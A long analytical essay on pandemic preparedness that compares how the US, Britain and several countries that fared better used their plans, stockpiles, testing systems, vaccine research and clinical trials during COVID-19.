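The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies, sent out most of its N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The government never replaced most of them. In early March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and 30 million surgical masks, about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials estimated the country would need in a severe pandemic.

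A government can make up for a small reserve if it can buy quickly, but American officials had known for months that this would be difficult. After Crimson Contagion, HHS warned that the country could not make enough masks, syringes or other supplies, that much of what it used came from abroad, and that other countries would keep their stocks for their own citizens. That warning is hard to reconcile with the department's 2017 plan, which said that changes to respirators and ventilators "should ensure better availability" in a future pandemic.

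HHS also estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as a dangerous influenza strain appeared, and it expected that any delay would let other buyers take the available supplies. Congress provided its first emergency funding for COVID-19, $8.3 billion for the whole response, on 6 March 2020, more than six weeks after the first American case.

The Defense Production Act offered another way to get supplies, since it lets the president require companies to put government orders first. NSC staff had listed its use among the decisions for a growing outbreak, but participants in the Crimson Contagion exercise did not know whether or how it applied to medical supplies in a pandemic, and the exercise ended without an answer. President Trump invoked the Act on 18 March 2020, and nine days later he directed the health secretary to use it to make General Motors produce ventilators.

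Planners had foreseen the mask shortage in considerable detail. The shortage also doesn't fit well with the claim that the country had the capacity to respond and failed to use it. Laboratories were idle in February 2020, but the country did not have the masks it needed. One Democratic and one Republican administration had left the mask reserve unfilled, and Congress had not paid to refill it.

### Washington and the states

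American states hold most of the legal power to close schools and businesses or order people to stay at home. NSC staff recognised this in 2016 but also assumed the public would look to Washington whenever an outbreak crossed state lines.

In Crimson Contagion, states did not know where to send requests for supplies, and because there was no standard form, they wrote them as essays. Federal officials often did not acknowledge the requests, so states sent duplicates. Three federal offices tracked different supplies in different systems. One state asked for all the ventilators it believed the government had set aside for it, but HHS assessed the state's needs itself and refused.

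The same arguments arose in the real pandemic in 2020. On 16 March President Trump told state governors to try to get respirators and ventilators themselves. States then bid against one another, and sometimes against the federal government, for the same goods. In early April Jared Kushner, the president's adviser and son-in-law, said that the national stockpile was not meant to be the states' stockpile. HHS had recorded this misunderstanding eight months earlier and had recommended publishing a strategy for deciding requests for stockpile supplies.

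Decisions about closures also diverged. During the exercise the CDC advised states to delay opening schools for six weeks, but many school districts make that choice themselves, and participants could not understand why some schools were open and others closed. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week. States were less willing to follow the CDC's advice until they knew they would receive federal disaster money. In 2020 California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March. Most other states followed over the next few weeks, and a few never did.

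Leadership of the federal response also changed hands. The health secretary first chaired the White House task force, the vice-president took it over in late February, and FEMA took charge of operations in mid-March. On 13 March the president used the disaster law that had confused participants in the exercise, and by 11 April he had approved a major disaster declaration for every state for the first time. The legal question therefore had a workable answer, which officials could have settled in advance with little effort.

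Some variation between states was reasonable, because the virus reached New York long before it reached much of the Midwest. The competition for supplies had no such justification. Federalism did not make it unavoidable either, since the federal government could legally have bought masks and distributed them by need. Australia is also a federation, and it had far fewer infections per head.

### What the Index's makers said

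In their April 2020 reply, the GHS Index team argued that the score had measured capacity and that the country had failed to use it fully. They said the Index had also recorded weaknesses besides the zero for public confidence in government. The United States ranked 175th of 195 countries on access to health care and 59th on political and social risks. It tied for 75th on hospital beds, with about 290 per 100,000 people.

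Not all of these weaknesses help to explain the deaths. Across 183 countries, Ledesma and colleagues found that those with better scores for access to care did not tend to have a lower CMR. The correlation was 0.14, which is slightly in the wrong direction and weak enough to be chance. For public confidence in the government, the correlation was −0.37, so countries with more trust tended to have a lower CMR. Access to care should also matter most after someone falls ill, whereas the American problem was mainly the number of infections. Poor access could still have increased infections if people without insurance avoided being tested, but the Index's ranking does not measure how often that happened.

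The reply's explanation of the US score of 98.2 for early detection and reporting is less prominent but more damaging. The team said that the Index did not consider testing by the states or how they reported their results to the national level, yet American testing depended on both. The team also cited a separate analysis, limited to indicators that mattered for COVID-19, in which the country still scored 76.8. If the score was still that high using only those indicators, different weights would not have revealed the problem.

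### Leadership, institutions or plans?

Some of the evidence against President Trump comes from his own words. Dahl, who studies intelligence failures, notes that the official who briefed Trump on 23 January 2020 told him the virus did not appear very deadly. But by 7 February Trump was telling the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded interview, that the virus was airborne and deadlier than severe influenza, while he continued to play it down in public. Dahl judges that Trump was much less receptive to warnings than George W. Bush had been before the attacks of September 2001.

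Dahl also thinks that blaming only the administration is too simple. Many state and local leaders, who made many of the most important decisions, were slow to act, as were governments elsewhere. The comparison with Britain supports him, since Britain had a different leader, a national health service and a more centralised government but also locked down late. The president did not cause the contamination of the test kit, and the stockpile had been short of masks for a decade.

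The early breakdowns can explain only part of the death toll, because more Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021 than in 2020. By 2021 laboratories could test on a huge scale, masks were easy to buy, and Joe Biden was president. The country also had vaccines earlier than most, thanks in part to Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that paid companies to develop and produce them. Many Americans declined to take them, and a better test in February 2020 or a fuller stockpile would not have changed that. Low trust is a more likely cause of their refusal, since Bollyky and colleagues found a link between trust and vaccination.

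Institutional weaknesses therefore seem to have mattered most in the first two months, when a central laboratory failed, the regulator was slow to adjust its rules and the lead agency could not direct the others. Leadership mattered more from March, when the president could have organised purchasing and given the public a consistent message. The American plans deserve less of the blame than the British strategy does. They raised many of the right questions, and the Crimson Contagion exercise showed that the answers to several were unfavourable. The plans' main fault was leaving decisions until the emergency. For example, HHS could have decided in 2018 which laboratories might use their own tests if the CDC's failed, but neither the checklist nor the influenza plan required this.

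Congressional committees have disagreed on much of this. The Senate committee stressed failures of surveillance at the CDC in its 2022 report. In the same month, a Democratic-controlled House subcommittee criticised the Trump administration for interfering politically in health agencies' work. Its Republican-controlled successor praised Trump's travel restrictions and vaccine programme in December 2024, and argued that long lockdowns and school closures had done more harm than good. The two subcommittees disagreed about what a good response would have been, and so about what the next plan should contain.

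The role of the intelligence agencies is also in dispute. The House intelligence committee concluded that they had been badly placed to give early warning. In 2020 Dahl thought they had shared what they knew reasonably well once news of the virus emerged, but in his 2023 article for Just Security he concluded that they had done little more than repeat public information, some of it misleading.

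## Did better plans help the countries that did well?

The poor results of the United States and Britain, which had the highest preparedness scores, do not show whether better plans would have saved lives. Judging that requires looking at countries that did well, and at any that kept to their plans when others abandoned theirs.

South Korea and Taiwan had rebuilt their preparations after earlier coronavirus outbreaks. New Zealand and Australia had influenza plans and went far beyond them. Sweden stayed closer to its earlier approach than its neighbours did. Hallett has described Singapore, Australia and Germany as better prepared than Britain.

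| Place | GHS rank, 2019 | Main preparation | What officials did with it | Excess mortality, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 9 | Reforms after MERS | Used and extended it | Close to normal |
| Taiwan | Not ranked | Disease law, and a command centre set up after SARS | Used and extended it | Close to normal |
| New Zealand | 35 | Influenza plan | Left it for elimination | Below normal |
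| Australia | 4 | Influenza plan | Adapted it, then went beyond it | Below normal |
| Singapore | 24 | Alert system set up after SARS | Used it, but missed a large risk | Close to normal |
| Sweden | 7 | Influenza planning based on voluntary measures | Mostly kept to it | Above normal, but lower than in most of Europe |
| Germany | 14 | Influenza plan | Adapted it | Above normal |

### South Korea after MERS

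South Korea had prepared for outbreaks before MERS, without much success. In 2007 its disease control agency set up a division for public health crises. In May 2015 a businessman brought MERS home from the Middle East and visited three hospitals before anyone recognised the disease. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. Five patients were the source of 153 of the infections (Kim 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*).

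Testing was slow. At first the agency did every test itself. It added 17 regional laboratories on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, when new cases were already falling. No MERS test had official approval, so hospitals used products sold only for research, and officials lost time working out which products were reliable. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), who work for the agency, give this account in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*.

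The National Assembly held nine hearings on the outbreak and asked for an audit. The government then gave the agency more authority and an operations centre staffed by epidemiologists around the clock. It also let regulators authorise unapproved test kits in an emergency, an idea Korean experts had borrowed from American law.

Officials first used that power in 2016, for MERS and Zika. They took about 60 days to authorise Zika kits, recruit private laboratories and start testing there, but only ten days for COVID-19. The country's first patient tested positive on 20 January 2020, and the agency passed its testing method to the regional laboratories, which could then test 2,000 people a day. It decided to bring in private laboratories when there were only four known patients, and on 28 January it invited manufacturers to apply. The next day it published its method so that companies could work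 from it, and regulators authorised the first kit on 4 February. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had completed training, passed a proficiency test and begun testing, and the country could test 20,000 people a day.

The extra capacity mattered within two weeks. On 18 February the agency reported a patient connected to a church in Daegu, and two days later it began testing about 9,000 church members. Testing them would have taken the country's entire capacity for four and a half days at the January rate, but it took less than half a day's capacity at the February rate.

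The agency had also rehearsed something close to the real event. RNZ (2020), New Zealand's public broadcaster, carried a Reuters report that on 17 December 2019 about two dozen Korean specialists worked through a scenario in which a family caught an unidentified pneumonia on a trip to China. They drew up a procedure for identifying the pathogen, and the agency used it when the first suspected patient appeared. The timing was a coincidence, but a laboratory task force had been preparing exercises about a new coronavirus since 2018 because of MERS. It had sorted unknown diseases into five groups by their symptoms and worked out how to rule out known causes for each, so its method did not depend on predicting the next virus.

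Kim compares this with the United States, the only other country that had a law on emergency authorisation before the pandemic. Both countries authorised their first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. The American law followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and was mainly meant to get drugs quickly to people who had been exposed. The Korean law, also shaped by an earlier emergency, was designed for finding infected people. It covered test kits but not new vaccines or medicines, and Kim thinks this helps to explain why South Korea was slower to authorise COVID-19 vaccines.

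The legal histories explain only some of the difference in testing. Korean officials checked several companies' kits against a published method, so one bad kit would not have stopped testing. In February, American authorities relied on a single kit, which was faulty.

The COVID-19 and Zika tests used the same technique, and Korean companies could make the materials. Park and colleagues have an interest in praising their agency's work, but they think a completely unfamiliar pathogen, or dependence on imports, would have meant a longer delay. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many Korean experts thought the reforms had not gone far enough, because the government had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases and the agency still answered to the health ministry. South Korea did well despite the unfinished reforms, perhaps because rapid testing kept the number of patients low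 enough that the lack of these hospitals mattered less.

### Taiwan after SARS

SARS caused 668 probable cases and 181 deaths in Taiwan in 2003, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. The government had already passed a modern disease law in 1999 and merged several bodies into a single disease control agency. Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) explain in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* that the law provides for a central platform to command other agencies. After SARS, the government added a standing command centre and put fever scanners in every airport.

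Officials began using these arrangements before they identified their first case on 21 January 2020. They started checking passengers on flights from Wuhan around New Year's Eve and activated the command centre on 20 January. From 7 February they turned away foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao, and required residents returning from the mainland to quarantine at home for 14 days, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*.

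By 6 June 2020, Taiwan had recorded 440 cases and seven deaths, and no locally acquired case since 13 April (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19*, 2020). Undercounting cannot explain so few deaths, since fewer people died in Taiwan from all causes in 2020 than in 2019.

Not everything Taiwan had learned from SARS was useful against COVID-19. Fever scanners suited SARS much better. Quarantine, however, did not depend on symptoms, and 14 days was long enough for most infections to become apparent. The command centre and the legal powers would have been useful against almost any infection.

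Taiwan also did this without a lockdown. *Five years on*, a BBC article (Baraniuk, 2025), lists it with Sweden, Uruguay and Iceland among the places that never severely restricted people's movements. Taiwan avoided a lockdown by keeping the virus out and tracing the few cases that got in, while Sweden let it spread more widely. Taiwan's method needed constant attention. Most of its roughly 850 deaths by the end of 2021 came from an outbreak that began that spring, after officials shortened the quarantine for airline crews.

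### New Zealand and Australia go beyond their plans

New Zealand's influenza planners were more optimistic than the British planners about the early stages of a pandemic. Before the "manage it" phase, their plan had a "keep it out" phase, in which officials would control the border, and a "stamp it out" phase, in which they would contain clusters of cases. The planners expected these phases to buy time. They did not expect to end local spread altogether and then hold the border until there was a vaccine, which is what elimination came to mean in 2020.

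New Zealand's government chose that course within weeks. It confirmed its first case on 28 February, closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March and locked the country down on 25 March, with about 200 known cases and no deaths. The country had few intensive care beds, which was a reason to act early, since its hospitals could not have coped with an epidemic like Italy's. A government that trusts its country's high preparedness score may feel less pressure to act early.

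Following the influenza plan through to "manage it" would have cost many lives. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that about five in every 1,000 infected New Zealanders died. If half of a population of five million had caught the virus before vaccines arrived, that rate gives

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.005 = 12{,}500 \text{ deaths}$$

Fewer people than normal died in 2020, partly because the border closure also kept out influenza. The government stopped trying to eliminate the virus in October 2021, and about 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two vaccine doses by the time it spread widely in early 2022.

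New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19 concluded in its first report, in November 2024, that elimination had worked, but that planning based on influenza had not prepared the government to carry it out. Officials had to improvise a national system of quarantine hotels and a way of deciding who could come home. The commission also thought that some vaccine mandates had been too broad or had lasted too long, and had reduced public trust in the government.

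Australia is a clearer example of this. Its health officials published a COVID-19 plan, adapted from the influenza plan, on 18 February 2020, before most countries had one. But it did not prepare them to close the border for almost two years or to quarantine everyone who arrived. Ministers announced compulsory hotel quarantine on a Friday, and it began that weekend. In Melbourne, the virus escaped from the hotels through staff and started a second wave, which caused about nine-tenths of Australia's COVID-19 deaths in 2020. The federal government's inquiry reported in October 2024 that existing plans had not covered border closures or quarantine on such a scale.

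Australia had far fewer deaths than Britain. Its ministers had no plan for quarantine when they decided to stop the virus at the border. Such a plan would probably have saved several hundred lives in Melbourne, but the decision saved many more.

### Sweden keeps closer to its approach

Swedish officials had expected to rely on advice and voluntary cooperation in a pandemic, and they largely did. They kept shops, restaurants and primary schools open, taught older pupils remotely, limited public gatherings to 50 people and asked everyone who could to work from home. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, complained in 2020 that other countries had forgotten everything specialists had discussed beforehand. The government later tightened the rules, and in January 2021 a new law let it close businesses.

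The contrast with the rest of the region is smaller than it looks. Baraniuk notes that Norway, Denmark and Finland closed schools and much of public life early, but did not confine people to their homes as Britain did.

By the middle of 2020, Sweden had reported about five times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Denmark and about ten times as many as Norway. Many of the dead were old people in care homes or receiving care at home. In December 2020, the official Corona Commission found that Sweden had failed to protect them, largely because the virus was so widespread in the community, and that long-standing weaknesses in elderly care had contributed.

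In its final report, in February 2022, Sweden's commission thought that relying on advice and voluntary measures had been basically right, and that people should keep as much personal freedom as possible. But it also thought the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, and it had earlier called the country's pandemic preparedness inadequate. Sweden's experience is therefore not evidence that faithfully following a good plan was enough.

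Over a longer period, Sweden did much better. Ingeborg Forthun of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health and colleagues, including some in Sweden, published a comparison of the four countries in 2024. She told Baraniuk that all four had similar numbers of excess deaths for their size, and that restrictions partly affected when those deaths occurred. Estimates by Wang and colleagues for 2020 and 2021 come to about 91 excess deaths a year per 100,000 people in Sweden, 94 in Denmark, 81 in Finland and only 7 in Norway. WHO's estimates for the same years put Sweden clearly above Denmark, though still below most of Europe. Sweden looks better in comparisons that run to the end of 2022, because the other three had many of their deaths that year.

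This is good evidence that Sweden did not have a catastrophe by European standards, but weaker evidence that its early deaths did not matter. If 1,000 people who would have died in 2020 die in 2022 instead, the three-year total is the same, but together they have lived another 2,000 years. Forthun said that Norway had probably kept some old and vulnerable people alive for longer. Some of them lived long enough to be vaccinated.

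The figures do not show that Britain's 2011 strategy was right either. British planners, like Swedish ones, relied on advice and public cooperation, but Sweden is more sparsely populated and many more of its people live alone. Nobody knows how Britain would have fared if it had kept to voluntary measures after 23 March 2020, when it had already recorded more than 300 deaths and infections were growing fast.

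### The UK Inquiry's comparison

Hallett's most direct international comparison is in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). She wrote that Singapore, Australia and Germany were "comparatively better prepared" and had "markedly lower death rates than the UK during the first six months", as quoted in LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. She argued that Britain's inability to test widely made lockdowns more likely.

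The comparison is fair for the period she chose. Scientists at the Charité hospital in Berlin designed one of the first tests for the virus in January 2020, and Germany had many private laboratories that could run it. Its local health offices traced contacts through the spring. But Germany's written plan, like Britain's, was for influenza, and officials added a supplement on COVID-19 only in March. Germany's advantage over Britain was mostly its laboratories and local staff.

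A six-month comparison also makes Germany look better than a longer one would, because it had a terrible second winter. Wang and colleagues put its excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 at about 121 deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 127 in the UK. WHO, after correcting an error in its German figures, put Germany well below the UK, and adjusting for age would probably favour Germany more because its population is older. But the gap was narrower than in June 2020. Germany's testing and tracing worked while there were few cases, but local offices could not keep up once there were many.

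Singapore is a better example of lasting success, though not of complete preparation. After SARS it introduced a colour-coded alert system, and in 2019 it opened a new national centre for infectious diseases. But officials had not planned properly for the crowded dormitories where hundreds of thousands of migrant workers lived, which accounted for more than 90% of the country's infections in 2020. Few of the workers died, mainly because they were young. The Lowy Institute's *The split seams in Singapore’s crisis controls*, a comment published in September 2026, warns that other countries in the region copy Singapore's crisis system without noticing the gaps that the country's own inquiries have described.

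It is also hard to tell how much preparation helped, because the three countries Hallett names were prepared and did well. A full test would include countries that appeared equally well prepared and did badly, most obviously the United States.

### Could something else explain the results?

#### Borders

Taiwan, New Zealand and Singapore are islands, Australia has no land borders, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Islands generally had lower excess mortality whatever their GHS scores. Geography cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain is an island too, and governments still had to decide to try to keep the virus out. LBC reports that about 6.8 million people arrived in Britain by air in February 2020 and 3.8 million in March, while the government only asked travellers from Wuhan and some other places to isolate themselves. By April, 93% of countries and territories had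 some control on international travel.

Closing the border early was not always necessary either. Hallett lists South Korea among the countries with early border measures, but it barred only travellers from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, and some Korean experts thought it should have barred everyone coming from China. South Korea's success depended more on finding cases inside the country.

#### Experience of earlier outbreaks

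The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in comments published by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), credits SARS and MERS for the better preparation of Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. This is plausible, but an outbreak may lead officials to change laws and laboratories, which another country could copy, or make the public more careful, which is much harder to reproduce. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* attributes South Korea's early response partly to painful memories of MERS, and people there were already used to wearing masks against dust and air pollution. The studies of South Korea and Taiwan cannot separate the two effects.

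Experience did not guarantee success either. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, the worst toll outside Asia, and the government created a national public health agency in response. Canada ranked fifth on the GHS Index and had lower excess mortality than the United States, but it fared far worse than Taiwan. COVID-19 killed thousands of people in Canadian care homes in the first wave.

#### Trust

The link between trust and infections could help explain why voluntary measures worked as well as they did in Sweden. It does little to explain why Sweden's first wave was so much worse than Norway's, since people in both countries trust one another and their governments more than people almost anywhere else do. Trust may make a response work better, but governments with similarly trusting populations can still choose different responses.

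#### Speed

The one thing the most successful governments had in common was that they made decisions quickly. Taiwan opened its command centre before it had a case, South Korea moved to expand testing when it had four cases, and New Zealand locked down 26 days after its first confirmed case, compared with 52 days in Britain. Speed and preparation overlap as explanations, because preparation makes some decisions faster. Korean regulators could not have authorised a private company's test kit in a week without the rule they had adopted after MERS. But New Zealand moved quickly towards a strategy it had not planned, so governments could decide early without having planned for that decision.

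#### Luck

New Zealand found its first case more than five weeks after South Korea did, and its ministers had watched hospitals in northern Italy fill up before they had to choose a response. British ministers had seen the same reports, but by then the virus was spreading widely in Britain. Sweden was unlucky that Stockholm's winter school holiday fell in the last week of February, when many families were skiing in the Alps just as the virus was spreading there. Oslo and Copenhagen had their holidays earlier. Unusually few people had died in Sweden in 2019, so more frail people were alive when the pandemic began. Both facts make policy look less responsible for Sweden's early toll, although neither explains a tenfold difference from Norway.

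### What so few cases can show

There are seven cases and at least five explanations, several of which overlap. South Korea and Taiwan had new laws, controlled borders, recent experience of a coronavirus and a public used to masks, all at the same time, so comparing countries cannot show how much each of these contributed. Choosing countries because they did well also makes any feature they share look like a cause, even if countries that did badly had it too.

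The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. New Zealand did well without a plan for the right virus. Keeping to a voluntary approach did not inevitably lead to the worst result in Europe. Governments with plans written for influenza could still change course, as New Zealand, Australia and Germany did with varying success.

The best evidence that preparation helped comes from comparing South Korea in 2015 with South Korea in 2020. Its geography and culture barely changed in that time, but its testing system did, and the time it needed to bring in private laboratories fell from 60 days with Zika to ten with COVID-19. Practice with the same technique explains some of that improvement, and the greater urgency in 2020 may explain some more, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than preparation for most of it. The comparison can't establish how many lives the 50 days saved,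 because there is no way to observe how the Daegu outbreak would have gone with the old testing system.

The result also depends on the period measured. South Korea and Taiwan had almost normal mortality through 2021, but both had large waves in 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant arrived. South Korea recorded about 17% more deaths from all causes in 2022 than in 2021. Most people there had been vaccinated by then, so the delay had still helped a great deal. Hong Kong had also learned from SARS and kept infections very low for two years, but most of its residents over 80 were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived, and about 9,000 people died in a few months.

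## Which advance preparations proved useful?

Delaying the virus helped South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand mainly because vaccines arrived within a year. Developers produced vaccines that quickly because some of them had worked for years on related viruses. British researchers used an existing hospital research network to find the first drug shown to reduce COVID-19 deaths. Britain had both the earlier virus research and the hospital network despite its poor pandemic strategy.

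### How the vaccines came so quickly

A coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter cells, so antibodies that attach to the spike can block infection. But the spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and spikes made in a laboratory often change to the later shape on their own. A vaccine that contains the spike in its earlier shape produces more useful antibodies.

Researchers had already solved this problem for respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections in babies. In 2013 a team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that included Barney Graham and Jason McLellan altered one of that virus's proteins so that it kept its early shape. The two men and their colleagues then studied the spike of MERS, which had appeared in 2012. In 2017 they reported that they could hold it in its early shape by replacing two neighbouring amino acids, the units that make up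 proteins, with proline, which is stiffer. The same change works at positions 986 and 987 of the SARS-CoV-2 spike. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both use it, and *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*, a 2026 review, calls it instrumental in producing a strong immune response.

Both vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for building proteins, and the recipient's cells use it to make the spike. To target a new virus, a manufacturer changes the mRNA sequence and keeps nearly everything else the same. For years, injected RNA caused inflammation and broke down before it reached many cells. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that changing one of RNA's building blocks largely prevented the inflammation. Other researchers learned to pack RNA into tiny particles of fat, and in 2018 American regulators approved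 the first drug that used them.

By 2019 NIH and Moderna were developing a MERS vaccine together and planning a rehearsal to see how fast they could make a vaccine against Nipah, a bat virus that causes occasional outbreaks in South Asia. COVID-19 emerged before the rehearsal took place. Chinese researchers published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 10 January 2020. NIH and Moderna settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January, and Moderna finished a first batch on 7 February. The first volunteer received a dose in Seattle on 16 March, 66 days after the genome was published.

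NIH had cut the time from genome to first trial dose from 20 months for SARS to a little over three months for a Zika vaccine in 2016. Even so, outsiders did not expect Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial to start as early as it did. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, a review from March 2020, expected the trial to begin by the end of April and warned that mRNA vaccines might need longer safety checks because none had yet reached the market.

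The large trials went quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 volunteers but needed only 170 cases of COVID-19 to measure the vaccine's effect. Eight of the cases were among vaccinated people and 162 were in a placebo group of almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was

$$1 - \frac{8}{162} \approx 0.95$$

MERS infects too few people for a large efficacy trial, which is one reason nobody had finished a MERS vaccine. British regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine against COVID-19 on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

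University of Oxford researchers also built on MERS work, but they used a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry a gene from the target virus into cells. They had tested a MERS version in people in 2018. Technopolis' *Evaluation of the UKVN Project 1.0 Final Report Case Studies* (2025) lists early trials of a MERS vaccine of this kind among the projects of the UK Vaccine Network, which the government had set up after the West African Ebola epidemic. Oxford gave volunteers the first doses of its COVID-19 vaccine on 23 April 2020, and British regulators authorised it on 30 December. The vaccine uses the spike without the two prolines, so the NIH design was helpful but not indispensable.

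Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which accompanied her April 2026 report on vaccines and drugs, cites an estimate that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 people aged 25 or over in England by March 2023. Such estimates depend on a model of what would have happened without vaccines and could be far off, but the benefit would be very large even if the true figure were half as high.

### Trials that could start at once

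Studies often miss the first weeks of an epidemic because each one needs ethical approval, contracts and forms. In 2011, after the influenza pandemic, researchers founded the International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infection Consortium (ISARIC) to do this work in advance. They wrote a general protocol for collecting data and samples from patients with any severe new infection, and a British ethics committee approved it in 2013. British researchers activated it on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the country confirmed its first cases. By 19 April they had enrolled 20,133 patients in 208 hospitals, enough to describe who was dying and which conditions raised the risk of death. The study did not test any treatment, so it is hard to say how many lives it saved.

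Britain also had treatment trials prepared in advance. After 2009 the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research in the health service, paid researchers to prepare several studies and hold them until the next influenza pandemic. Wei Shen Lim, a chest physician in Nottingham, designed one to test a low dose of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, in hospital patients with influenza. That trial never started, but Lim later helped to run RECOVERY, which tested dexamethasone against COVID-19 at the same daily dose.

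Peter Horby, who advised the government on respiratory viruses, created the RECOVERY trial with Martin Landray, a fellow Oxford professor. They enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, about nine days after drafting the protocol. Horby had also worked on a trial of the antiviral remdesivir in Wuhan, which ended early because the city ran out of new patients.

*Chapter 9* of the UK government's technical report on the pandemic explains that, at that point, nobody knew which existing drugs deserved a trial. Horby and Landray's design let them test several at once. Doctors filled in a short online form, and a computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later. The drugs shared one comparison group, which reduced the number of patients needed, and the researchers could drop or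 add drugs without starting a new trial.

On 16 June 2020, 89 days after the first patient enrolled, the RECOVERY trial's investigators announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed help with breathing. The table gives the figures they later published.

| Patients at the start of treatment | Died within 28 days, usual care | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Patients treated per death avoided |
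|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% | 8 |
| On oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% | 34 |
| Neither | 14.0% | 17.8% | No benefit |

The last column is 1 divided by the difference in death rates, not adjusted for small differences in age between the groups. Doctors needed a large trial to learn that dexamethasone helped only the sicker patients. Hallett cites an estimate that by March 2021 the drug had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide.

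Horby and Landray improvised the protocol, but an existing research system carried it out. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a comparison of national research systems, credits the NIHR network, which grew out of a 2006 research strategy and already connected 176 hospital trusts. Hospitals already had research nurses, and officials could direct them. On 16 March the health department told NIHR staff to put national COVID-19 studies first. This disadvantaged patients with other diseases. *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* reports that the network stopped setting up studies that were not on the national list.

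Most other countries lacked a system like this, and many researchers ran trials that were too small. American regulators later judged that only about 5% of the patient groups in COVID-19 treatment trials were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer.

Researchers were also able to use an existing trial to test COVID-19 treatments. Since 2016 an international team had been running REMAP-CAP, which compares treatments for severe pneumonia in intensive care and was designed with a pandemic in mind. The team began enrolling COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and found that tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, reduced deaths.

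### Two organisations that nobody had planned

The British government created its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 and put its chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, and a deputy chief medical officer in charge. On 5 May Matt Hancock, the health secretary, asked Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, to chair it. In her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham recalled telling the prime minister that the chances of success were small but that he was right to pay for vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

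The UK Vaccine Taskforce looked for vaccines that could enter trials in 2020 and reach Britain early. According to its own account of the year (UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020), it put Pfizer's vaccine ahead of Moderna's because Moderna was likely to deliver up to four months later. By the end of 2020 it had reserved doses of seven vaccines of four types.

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on 15 May 2020, worked in much the same way but with far more money. Its managers backed two vaccines of each of three types and paid companies to start mass production while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away. Pfizer refused development money but in July accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses. Like the Taskforce, Warp Speed had a leader from industry, Moncef Slaoui, who had run the vaccine business at the drug company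 GSK. An army general managed its logistics.

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and America's Operation Warp Speed both built on a great deal of earlier work. Hallett attributes Britain's success partly to decades of research on vaccine technology, the country's clinical research system and the UK Vaccine Network. But the Taskforce had little manufacturing capacity to draw on. Britain had no factory for mRNA vaccines, and a planned national vaccine manufacturing centre was not due to open until 2022. Warp Speed used the NIH spike design, clinics that had spent years testing HIV vaccines, and a federal agency created in 2006 to pay companies for emergency drugs and vaccines. It also used the emergency authorisation law that had served American test developers badly in February 2020.

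NHS Test and Trace, which the British government set up in May 2020, suggests that money and urgency were not enough without such preparation. It too was improvised under a leader with a business background, with a budget of £37 billion over two years. In March 2021 Parliament's spending watchdog found no clear evidence that it had made a measurable difference to the pandemic. The comparison is imperfect, because a good vaccine works for almost anyone who accepts it, while tracing works only if people then stay at home.

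Warp Speed did worse at delivery, which its managers left largely to the states. They aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but health workers had given about 3 million doses by then.

### Preparations that did little

Governments had put much of their influenza money into antiviral drugs. Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on Relenza between 2006 and 2013. Both drugs block neuraminidase, an enzyme that new influenza viruses need to break away from an infected cell. SARS-CoV-2 has no neuraminidase, so the stock was useless against it. The drugs' value against influenza was also in doubt. A 2014 review of the manufacturers' trials found that Tamiflu shortened an adult's symptoms by less than a day and found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

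Several governments also had contracts that entitled them to influenza vaccine once a pandemic began. These were of no use in 2020 either.

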